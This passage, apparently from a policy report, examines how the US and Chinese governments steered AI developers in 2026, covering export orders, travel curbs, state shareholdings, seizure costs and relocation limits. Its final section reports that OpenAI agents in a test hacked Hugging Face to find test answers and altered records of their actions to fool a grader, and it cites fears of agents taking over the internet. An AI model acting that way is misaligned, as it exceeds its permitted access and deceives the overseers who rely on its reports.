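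Anthropic's concessions were smaller than they looked, because it had been letting federal evaluators test its models before release for nearly two years and the June 2 order already invited developers to provide early access. The government gained more from the precedent of approving a model. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick announced his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, Trump had expressly declined to authorize any requirement for such approval.

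The administration also had reasons to settle. Since July 2025 it had been promoting packages of American AI to allies. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) contrasts the order with that policy. Each week of the shutdown gave foreign customers another reason to look for other suppliers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depended on selling their best models worldwide, and a Deutsche Bank strategist warned that a lasting restriction would be bad for American technology companies.

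### OpenAI's staged release

The White House cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it opened a limited preview and shared the participants' names with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

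The reported purpose was to let intelligence agencies look for threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said it did not want government previews to become a permanent requirement. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared a general release for July 9 after technical tests and discussions.

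OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and formally it was, but the request came within two weeks of a competitor losing its best models overnight. A person familiar with the Anthropic order had told Axios that it created "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would no longer defy the White House. OpenAI's response fits that prediction, although the company might have agreed anyway. The 13-day delay did OpenAI little harm, and because it came before launch, the company didn't have to withdraw a product that customers already used.

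The request is also some evidence that the government was not targeting only Anthropic, since it asked OpenAI, which had much better political relations, to accept a similar restriction. But OpenAI could negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after releasing a model that officials had known about in advance. A source close to Anthropic said the government had been told of the June 9 date several times and had not objected.

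### Allied countries without access

The order applied equally to allies and adversaries. Anthropic already prohibited use of its products in China, so most of the legitimate users who lost access abroad were in friendly countries. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

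In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. They argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defense, because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. They caution that the danger is mostly in the future, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failures such as unpatched software.

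Few of these countries can build a replacement. The cost of training the best models rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, sharing capacity with neighbors and keeping open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a fallback.

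Open-weight models are a limited fallback. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on 41 software vulnerabilities. It never became fully able to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in about 20 cases. A country that relied on Kimi K3 would have a weaker tool for finding serious flaws, from a company in another state that might also restrict access to future versions.

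Allied governments therefore had only poor alternatives to American models in June, but the order gave them a reason to improve them. A group of US senators made this argument in August in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They warned that if officials could suspend American models without notice under unpublished requirements, customers would keep those models out of critical work and inexpensive Chinese models would benefit.

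Allied organizations in Project Glasswing also waited longer than American ones. The June 26 exemption restored access to Mythos 5 only for organizations in the United States. When Fable 5 returned to the public, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for its international security partners.

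## State direction of AI developers in China, 2020 to 2026

Leading Chinese AI developers rarely refuse their government in public, and none is known to have sued it over an AI model. Chinese officials have less need to threaten a company openly, because they can influence it through its permits, shareholders, staff and suppliers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this "state steering" and argues that a government with so many other tools has little reason to take a company over. Published rules describe some of these tools, but much of what outsiders know about their use comes from unnamed sources.

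### Alibaba and Ant, 2020 to 2021

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing financial regulators of stifling innovation. Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, was about to sell roughly $34 billion of shares in the largest public offering ever. Regulators summoned Ma on November 2, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling through its rivals.

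Official notices document all these actions, but not the motive. Regulators had a real concern about Ant, which arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk. But the timing suggested to other founders that criticizing regulators was dangerous. Alibaba publicly accepted its fine, and Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. Two years later, President Xi Jinping invited Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, to a meeting of private entrepreneurs.

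### Registration, shareholdings and party committees

Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a developer must register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the Chinese public. The rules also require a security assessment. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, after officials approved it. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

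Chinese regulators require developers to train certain restrictions into their models, whereas the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop restrictions. Chinese regulators also have leverage before a product goes on sale. A developer that objects can't sell its product in China, so it loses revenue without any official having to punish it.

The state also buys small stakes, often called golden shares, that carry rights far beyond their size. In April 2021 an investment company owned by state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Company records show the purchase and the board seat, but not whether the director has ever influenced ByteDance's AI models.

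Communist Party rules call for a party organization in any company with at least three party members. In September 2020 the party's leadership told officials to strengthen the party's guidance of private business. The clearest example of a technology founder responding to such pressure came earlier, in April 2018, when ByteDance's Zhang Yiming apologized publicly and promised to strengthen party work inside the company after regulators closed one of its apps, which was used for sharing jokes. Companies disclose little about what their party organizations decide, so the effect of these organizations on AI development is harder to judge than that of the other levers.

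### Limits on travel

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country rather than their rank, according to the version of the story in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and state executives, but seldom by employees of private companies. By late September some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither establishes how many people the limits cover.

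Published rules on exit bans took effect on September 15. The Herald Business' *China tightens exit rules to curb technology and talent outflows* explains that agencies may impose the bans on citizens who have broken export rules in a way that could harm industrial or technology security. Officials told the state newspaper Global Times that ordinary travelers would not notice a difference (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026), which may be true for most people. The reported approval system goes further than these rules, because it applies to engineers who are not accused of breaking any law.

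### Guidance on chips

Chinese developers prefer to train on chips from the American company Nvidia, while their government wants them to help build a domestic chip industry. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei. DeepSeek's attempts failed repeatedly, even with Huawei engineers helping on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for running the finished model.

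The report said the failure was a main reason DeepSeek missed a planned release in May 2025. The company released V4 in April 2026, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. Huawei's chips probably do not explain the whole delay, since DeepSeek had returned to Nvidia chips by August 2025.

By 2026 the US government was willing to sell China the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, but Beijing was limiting purchases. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told developers they could apply for some by stating how many they wanted and why. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) put the likely total at up to 200,000, less than half of what companies had requested. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training capacity without giving up on self-sufficiency.

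The first shipments of Nvidia H200 chips went to ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). US licenses were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required them to keep most of these outside the mainland. By November, several large companies had each received about 10,000. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong warehouses awaiting Beijing's permission, according to Reuters sources quoted in The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing’s Import Curbs*.

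In November the US Commerce Department made the shortage worse by restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in other countries. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that Tencent may move up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget, originally at least 30 billion yuan, to Chinese suppliers. Z.ai's next flagship model is behind schedule, and Moonshot AI has warned that major releases could take more than a year instead of six months. These delays come mainly from the US rules, but they push developers toward the domestic chips Beijing already wanted them to use.

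### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding. It began in China, then moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and stopped serving Chinese users. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. Chinese regulators began reviewing the purchase in January, and in March they reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China. Meta completed the deal anyway and built some of Manus's technology into its own products.

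On April 27, 2026, China's top economic planning agency announced that it had prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the companies to undo it. The agency did not explain what danger it saw. Officials said they were applying ordinary foreign investment law, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Security review decisions are final under that law, so Meta had no ordinary appeal to a Chinese court.

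The companies undid Meta's acquisition of Manus after the agency's order. Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back for $2 billion, and it became independent again on September 1 under its founders, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites a person familiar with the agency's thinking who had doubted that anyone could undo a completed deal, and who called the order mainly a warning and a way to build leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump.

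Beijing thus forced a sale between an American company and one based in Singapore, although Singapore's government said nobody had broken its laws. It probably helped Beijing that the founders were in China and barred from leaving, since moving a company's registration abroad is easier than getting its founders out. Complying also cost Meta fairly little, because it recovered roughly what it had paid.

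### What leverage developers keep

Moving abroad used to be a developer's best outside option. Founders called it "Singapore-washing" and hoped it would keep both Beijing and Washington from interfering (Small, 2026, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*). The Manus order made moving much riskier, and officials have reportedly investigated several other AI startups that moved.

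New export rules would make it harder for AI companies to escape Chinese control by moving abroad. On October 16 the Commerce Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. It also immediately began requiring companies to register such exports, including any transfer of a technology to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says this requirement codifies the Manus case, because moving a company's headquarters would no longer put its technology outside Chinese control. The list was still a proposal on December 3, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Engineers can still emigrate early in their careers, before officials consider them important, but that does little to help an established company.

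Publishing model weights gives developers a different kind of leverage. Nobody can recall weights that people around the world have downloaded, and open models have won Chinese companies foreign users whom Beijing also values. The proposed rules would require an export license for the weights and core technology of the largest models. In ChinaTalk's reading, a model would qualify if it passed any one of three thresholds:

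- training with at least 10²⁶ operations, which no released Chinese model had reached by October
- at least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights), which four Chinese models had
- a place in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, use or safety

However, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the rule covers models trained on "important data," a legal category for information whose release could harm national security or social stability. If that condition applies to every threshold, the rule is much narrower.

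The Commerce Ministry promised nearly automatic licenses for open releases and said it would not control technology that was already public. It also said that selling access to a model over the internet would not count as exporting it, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026). The US export order of June, by contrast, treated any foreigner's use of Anthropic's models as an export. Developers in China have a mild reason to keep weights private, since selling access requires no license, but they also have a reason to publish large models quickly, before the rules become final. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is allowing open releases while making clear that it could stop them.

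Developers' strongest leverage is that the state needs them to succeed. The Cairo Review argues that officials can compel cooperation more easily than they can produce a leading model, because a company under heavy control may lose its best researchers. In the bargaining test's terms, harsh treatment would do the state a lot of harm (a high *C*). This protects the industry better than any single company, because China has several strong developers and officials could punish one while relying on the others.

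### Agreement, fear or private bargaining

The lack of open conflict could mean that Chinese developers agree with their government, fear it, or bargain with it in private. The explanation may vary by issue.

Chinese developers and the government most plausibly agree on cybersecurity. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models while the export ban was still a draft. Z.ai had reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organizations about software flaws in August, two months before the proposal. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has said publicly that models will soon be capable of real harm. American developers have restricted their best hacking models for similar reasons, so the Chinese firms' caution alone is not evidence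 that the state coerced them.

Fear better explains what executives do not say. In November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the new American chip rule "sets everyone back in China," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Beijing's import limits also kept chips from Tencent, but Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about the chips held in Hong Kong. A Chinese developer has little hope that a court will block an official order (a high *s*). Its founders may also lose the freedom to travel, a more personal threat than any the Pentagon made to Amodei.

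There are also signs that developers bargain with the government in private. The chip quota looks like a compromise, since developers got far less than they asked for but Beijing had previously refused most purchases. In July the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to advanced models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The October draft was much less strict on open releases. The companies may have won that change, but it may also reflect Xi's endorsement of open source in a speech on July 17. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for security and control in that speech, so officials still had a choice.

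Better evidence could separate the three explanations:

| Evidence | Agreement | Fear | Private bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts from founders and staff who have left China with their families | They still defend the rules | They criticize rules they had accepted in silence | They describe offers and counteroffers |
| Companies' comments on the export draft, compared with the final rules | Few requests for change | Few requests, even where the rules would hurt | Specific requests, some of them granted |
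| Timing of new restrictions on models | Before officials ask | Soon after a warning, at many companies together | After officials offer something in return |

Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model in November, soon after the export draft. The timing suggests state pressure, but Alibaba had also kept a top model private earlier in the year, apparently for business reasons, so the reason is unclear. Transpacifica suggests watching for closed releases from developers that used to publish their best models. If DeepSeek and Moonshot both withheld their best models soon after an official warning, state pressure would be a much more likely explanation than business strategy.

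## Seizure, state shareholdings and relocation: the debate in 2026

American officials have fewer ways than Chinese officials to steer a developer without owning it. After the Pentagon's ultimatum in February 2026, people began to argue openly about what would happen if the government and a developer stopped bargaining. The government might nationalize the developer or take only some of its shares, and the developer might move abroad, withdraw its products or publish its model, though most of these moves would badly hurt the side that made them.

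### Keeping a seized company at the frontier

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier laboratory, assumes that a determined government can change the law and asks what the government would own after nationalizing a lab.

A steel mill can keep making steel under new managers because the process is well known, but frontier laboratories have no fixed process for training models. Researchers choose the settings for a training run partly by guesswork, and when a run disappoints they may need weeks to find out why. Much of what they learn is never written down. The people who know it can join a rival at will, because California does not enforce non-compete agreements, and many are already rich enough to quit. Meta hired leading researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but at the time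 of the essay it had not caught up with the best laboratories.

In jhallard's scenario, the government forces Anthropic to retrain Claude without certain refusals. Employees stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and reorganizing their teams slows everyone else. Investors worry that the state will take what they paid for. The company then struggles to pay for computing power, and the government guarantees its debts in return for board seats. Security clearances divide the staff, customers gradually leave, and officials end up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

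The events of 2026 tested part of this. Investors did not abandon Anthropic after the blacklisting, and in November it raised more than $100 billion. But nobody forced its engineers to do work they objected to, so the central claim about staff remains untested.

The government would also get fewer computers than it might expect. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic depends on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half of the company's roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, mostly for computing, is due through 2030. That comes to roughly $100 billion a year. Private customers cover much of this cost as long as they keep buying, but taxpayers would have to cover it if the government switched the company to secret work.

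The Trump administration has asked for much less than that. Its 2027 defense request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the money was part of a $350 billion package that had stalled in Congress by early December.

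Automation may weaken the argument about staff, as jhallard concedes. A laboratory that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers fails under pressure, but one run by 15 executives with largely automated research would look more like a defense contractor, which the government knows how to manage. The government might therefore gain control by waiting. In September 2026 Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. Threatening to quit probably gives researchers less leverage each year, although writing code is only part of research and the people who decide which experiments to run may be the last that models can replace.

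### The legal bar and the price

No statute clearly lets a president seize an AI company, and the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure ruling means the president would need one. The Defense Production Act once included powers to take over property, but those sections have expired, according to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Congress could pass a new law. The Cairo Review sees early contingency planning in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

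Even if a statute authorized a seizure, the government would have to pay. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and courts normally set this at the fair market value on the day of the taking. Anthropic has had a public share price since November 19, so the compensation can be roughly estimated.

The shares closed at $126 on December 4, which valued the company at about $1.66 trillion, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). That figure appears to count only shares already issued. Options, restricted stock and similar rights are property too, and their holders would also want payment. At the offering price of $83, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion without these and $1.5 trillion with them, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Scaling the larger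 figure to the December price gives

$1.5 trillion × (126 ÷ 83) ≈ $2.28 trillion

For comparison, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion for the fiscal year that began in October. The administration wanted about $1.45 trillion.

| | Issued shares only | With options and restricted stock |
|---|---|---|
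| Anthropic's value at $126 a share | $1.66 trillion | $2.28 trillion |
| In years of defense spending, at the Senate committee's figure | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| In years of defense spending, at the administration's figure | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The net cost would be somewhat lower because some option holders would have to pay to exercise their options, and the government would acquire the company's cash, which was $131 billion even before the share offering, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The government could also sell the company later, as it did with its General Motors shares after rescuing the carmaker in 2009. But if jhallard is right, a seized laboratory would lose most of its value before the government could resell it.

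The price the government would have to pay would depend heavily on the date of the seizure. On November 25 the shares briefly fell to $73.85, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. At that price the issued shares were worth about $970 billion, almost $700 billion less than nine days later. Officials could not pay less by frightening investors first, because courts generally disregard a fall in value caused by the threat of a taking. But lawyers could spend years arguing over how much of a fall the threat had caused.

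None of this would physically stop a government in an emergency. The Constitution does not require payment in advance as long as the owners can sue for the money afterward. The price mainly gives Congress a reason to refuse the necessary law and officials a reason to look for a cheaper option.

### Taking only the weights, or only a veto

A government might need only a copy of the model weights. Copying them would leave the company with its staff, its customers and its own copy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property the government must pay for taking. The amount depends on what the owner loses. If the copy stayed secret and the company's sales continued, the payment could be a small fraction of the company's market value.

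Officials would still need legal authority. A 1910 law lets the government use a patented invention without permission and leaves the owner to sue for payment, but it does not cover trade secrets.

The Pentagon's copy of Claude shows the limits of taking only a model's weights. By jhallard's estimate, a model obtained this way would fall behind the frontier within three months, and within a year it might trail models that hobbyists can run at home. It would also still refuse the requests it was trained to refuse. The case for taking only the weights is strongest in a short crisis, when a few months of use might be enough. For example, a government that feared an imminent cyberattack might want a model that could find flaws in the government's networks before attackers do.

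A veto over releases would cost even less. The Cairo Review argues that the power to decide when a model is safe to release now matters more than ownership, and expects Washington to build up control in three stages. Officials first obtain reports and test results. They then set conditions on training runs, releases and users. In the third stage, they draw the company into classified work and give it priority for chips and electricity. Outright nationalization would come only if these failed or a crisis struck. Four developments could push the government further along:

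- a model with widely recognized dangerous abilities
- a major training run that officials discover too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough

In June the Commerce Department reached something like the second stage in one afternoon, without a law written for the purpose. Its export order took two models off the market, and the department owed Anthropic nothing for the lost sales. A restriction can count as a taking if it destroys nearly all of a property's value, but a claim based on an 18-day license requirement would be very weak. The Cairo Review adds that cloud companies may come to share this power, since Amazon's warning helped prompt the order.

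A government can use a veto to block a model it fears, but not to make a developer build one. In February the Pentagon wanted a model on terms its developer rejected, so the power to block releases would not have helped.

### Federal shares in Intel and US Steel

The government can also become a part owner, and under Trump it has done so in two very different ways.

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, explains that it converted $11.1 billion in subsidies into the shares under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that supports American chip factories. The stake is passive, with no board seat, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Intel was losing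 money and wanted the subsidies, so it had little reason to resist the deal.

Japan's Nippon Steel needed the US government's approval on national security grounds to buy US Steel. Trump allowed the sale in June 2025 in return for a single "golden share," which pays no dividend but gives the government some control over the company. The president can appoint one director and can block a move of the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, a transfer of jobs or production abroad, the early closure of certain plants, or a cut in the $11 billion of investment that Nippon had promised. In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but it dropped the plan after the administration threatened to use its rights.

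A stake like the US government's in Intel would give a government little leverage in a dispute over usage restrictions. A golden share could be much more useful, since its terms could cover release dates, safeguards or a move abroad. The Chinese state holds similar rights in ByteDance's main subsidiary.

### Proposals for shares in AI developers

OpenAI, itself a developer, has been the most prominent advocate of public shareholdings in American AI. In April 2026 it proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses on behalf of every citizen. Chief executive Sam Altman first raised the idea with the administration in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. On June 5 Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public." Thubron reports that the preliminary talks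 were about companies donating shares. Anthropic was reportedly not involved.

The proposals differed greatly in size. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had met Altman that week, wanted the public to own half. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for such a transfer. A month later, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5%, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion at its valuation of $852 billion, and the same stake in Anthropic would be worth about $83 billion at the December price. The two stakes together would be worth roughly $370 for each person in the United States.

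By early December no American frontier developer had announced that it was giving or selling shares to the federal government.

Canada went further with a smaller company. In October it agreed to invest up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in the Toronto developer Cohere, in stages, with regular reports on the jobs and investment the company creates in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake*. Bloomberg's *Canada’s Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027* reports that the funding round valued Cohere at more than $20 billion, so the government's share would be at most about 6%. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the deal gave Canadians "a seat at the table." It is unclear how much control the government gets, and BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* notes complaints about the opaque terms.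 Cohere wanted the money, so the deal is weak evidence of how a government would fare with an unwilling developer.

Altman's offer makes sense as bargaining. A company that volunteers shares can help choose the terms, and if every rival gives up the same percentage, none gains an advantage. Critics quoted in Thubron's article warned of a conflict of interest, because the government would regulate companies it profits from. That conflict might protect a developer. If the government owned 5% of Anthropic and cut the company's value by a tenth, it would lose about $8 billion on paper. But this is less than 1% of a year's defense spending, and an angry official might not care. A stake in OpenAI alone would be worse for Anthropic, because some of the customers the government scared away from Claude would probably go to OpenAI.

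Ordinary shares would not give the government a say in Anthropic's decisions. The company's seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide how to cast it. To get a say, officials would have to negotiate separate rights, as they did at US Steel.

### Whether a frontier developer could leave

Redwood Research argues that a developer facing a seizure or a hostile president probably could not move abroad, even if it wanted to. To escape American pressure, it would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, because the government could still act through any US cloud company or bank it used.

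US export rules cover advanced AI chips, and shipping them abroad counts as an export even if the company keeps them. Smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time. A frontier developer would need millions, which sit in data centers that officials can easily watch and that mostly belong to other companies. The company could leave those chips behind and buy new ones, but the US government could threaten to cut off foreign chipmakers from American equipment and software if they sold to the developer.

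The president could block the money for a company's move abroad with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once he declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the act lets him freeze assets and forbid transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. A move abroad would involve many such transactions. Nearly every large bank in the world wants to do business in the United States, so few would help a company under sanctions pay its employees.

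Weights are easier to carry, because they fit on a small number of disks. But in June the Commerce Department showed that it could require a license for a named model within hours. Redwood Research adds that if a leading model suddenly appeared abroad without a long training run, investigators would know where it came from and could arrest the executives responsible.

Redwood Research concludes that developers cannot gain leverage by threatening to relocate. Milder threats have failed too. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI law being drafted there, but he took it back within days.

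The legal argument has some gaps. An American company's decision to leave is hard to describe as a threat from abroad. The emergency act also exempts "informational materials," and in 2020 judges blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for that reason. A developer would surely argue that weights are information. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling would help the developer less because, as Redwood Research points out, that case was about taxes rather than a ban on transactions. A court might allow some money or weights to leave the country, but the chips would almost certainly have to stay.

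A slow departure would be harder to stop, because a company could spend several years hiring more people abroad and renting foreign data centers, with an ordinary business reason for each step. Redwood Research expects officials to notice and object. But a developer with large foreign operations would have a better outside option than one without them, even if it never left.

Other countries would struggle to make a good enough offer. Canada is giving its new sovereign wealth fund 25 billion Canadian dollars, about $17.9 billion, and the fund may buy shares in Canadian AI companies. Even if Anthropic became Canadian and received the entire fund, the money would cover only about a quarter of the roughly $70 billion it owes for computing within a year. An allied government would also face pressure from Washington, which has forced foreign banks to disclose Americans' accounts and threatened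 allies over chip exports to China.

None of these powers keep individual engineers in the country, and Redwood Research and jhallard disagree about how much their departure would matter. Redwood Research thinks that emigrants' knowledge alone is probably not enough to compete with American companies. In one of jhallard's possible endings, researchers and investors gradually leave until the frontier moves to foreign laboratories or to models that anyone can download. Seizing a company could work if chips and weights matter most, since emigrants would achieve little without them. But if unwritten knowledge matters most, seizure is futile and losing the staff is a disaster. Meta's experience suggests that the value lies in a team that already works well together, which would be hard for a government to seize and for departing employees to rebuild abroad.

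### Resigning, switching off and publishing the weights

Mass resignation carries the least legal risk, because the Constitution forbids forced labor and the government therefore can't order researchers to keep working. The threat of it worked against OpenAI's board in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and he was back within five days. But Microsoft had offered them all jobs. People who left a developer in protest against the government would most likely join an American competitor, which would give the government a better substitute for the developer they left. The threat would be much stronger if employees of several companies refused the same work, as the signatories of February's open letter hoped.

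Foreign employees would take the biggest personal risk. Someone on an H-1B work visa who quits generally has up to 60 days to find a new employer or leave the country. Politico reported that Anthropic's prospectus lists visa decisions affecting its staff among the ways officials might retaliate against the company. If executives organized a walkout to defeat an order under the Defense Production Act, prosecutors could also accuse them of willfully disobeying it, which carries up to a year in prison.

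Withdrawing a product puts more of the cost on the company. Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year in October, so withdrawing all its products would cost it about $220 million a day in sales. Most customers pay by usage, but many of Anthropic's computing bills are fixed, and according to its prospectus, slower growth alone could raise the risk of default. Customers with contracts could sue. The government could respond with a priority order under the Defense Production Act, and its own copies of the models on classified networks would keep running. Anthropic did switch off two models in June, but it did so to comply with an order, not as a threat.

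A developer can withdraw a product more selectively. According to jhallard, Anthropic cut off staff at xAI who had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic would lose little by treating a government contractor the same way, but doing so would give the Pentagon the best possible evidence for its claim that it cannot rely on the company.

Publishing the weights is the only step that nobody could reverse. It would rule out exclusive state control and destroy most of the company's business, because competitors could sell the same model. Export rules generally do not apply to technology that is already public, so a developer under no restrictions might be able to publish its weights lawfully. Once the Commerce Department required a license for the model, anyone who deliberately published it would risk up to 20 years in prison. Shareholders could sue in either case.

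A threat by Anthropic to publish its model weights would also be hard to believe. The company keeps its strongest hacking model from the general public because it thinks the model is dangerous, and publishing the weights would make it available to criminals and hostile governments. A developer with fewer scruples would still have to warn officials before it could gain anything from the threat, and they could impose a license requirement the same day.

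## Voluntary pledges, secret review and the cryptography pause, September to December 2026

In the fall of 2026, the leading American developers asked for binding limits on their own work and wanted the rules to cover their rivals too. The Trump administration preferred pledges and private requests, which let officials act quickly without publishing a standard that a court could hold them to.

### Amodei's September proposal

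In July, OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. Its AI agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to look for test answers. They then tried to fool the automated grader by changing the records of their actions, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer should act as if this had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could take over the entire internet. He also thought AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

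He proposed slowing down in three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same within a day, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

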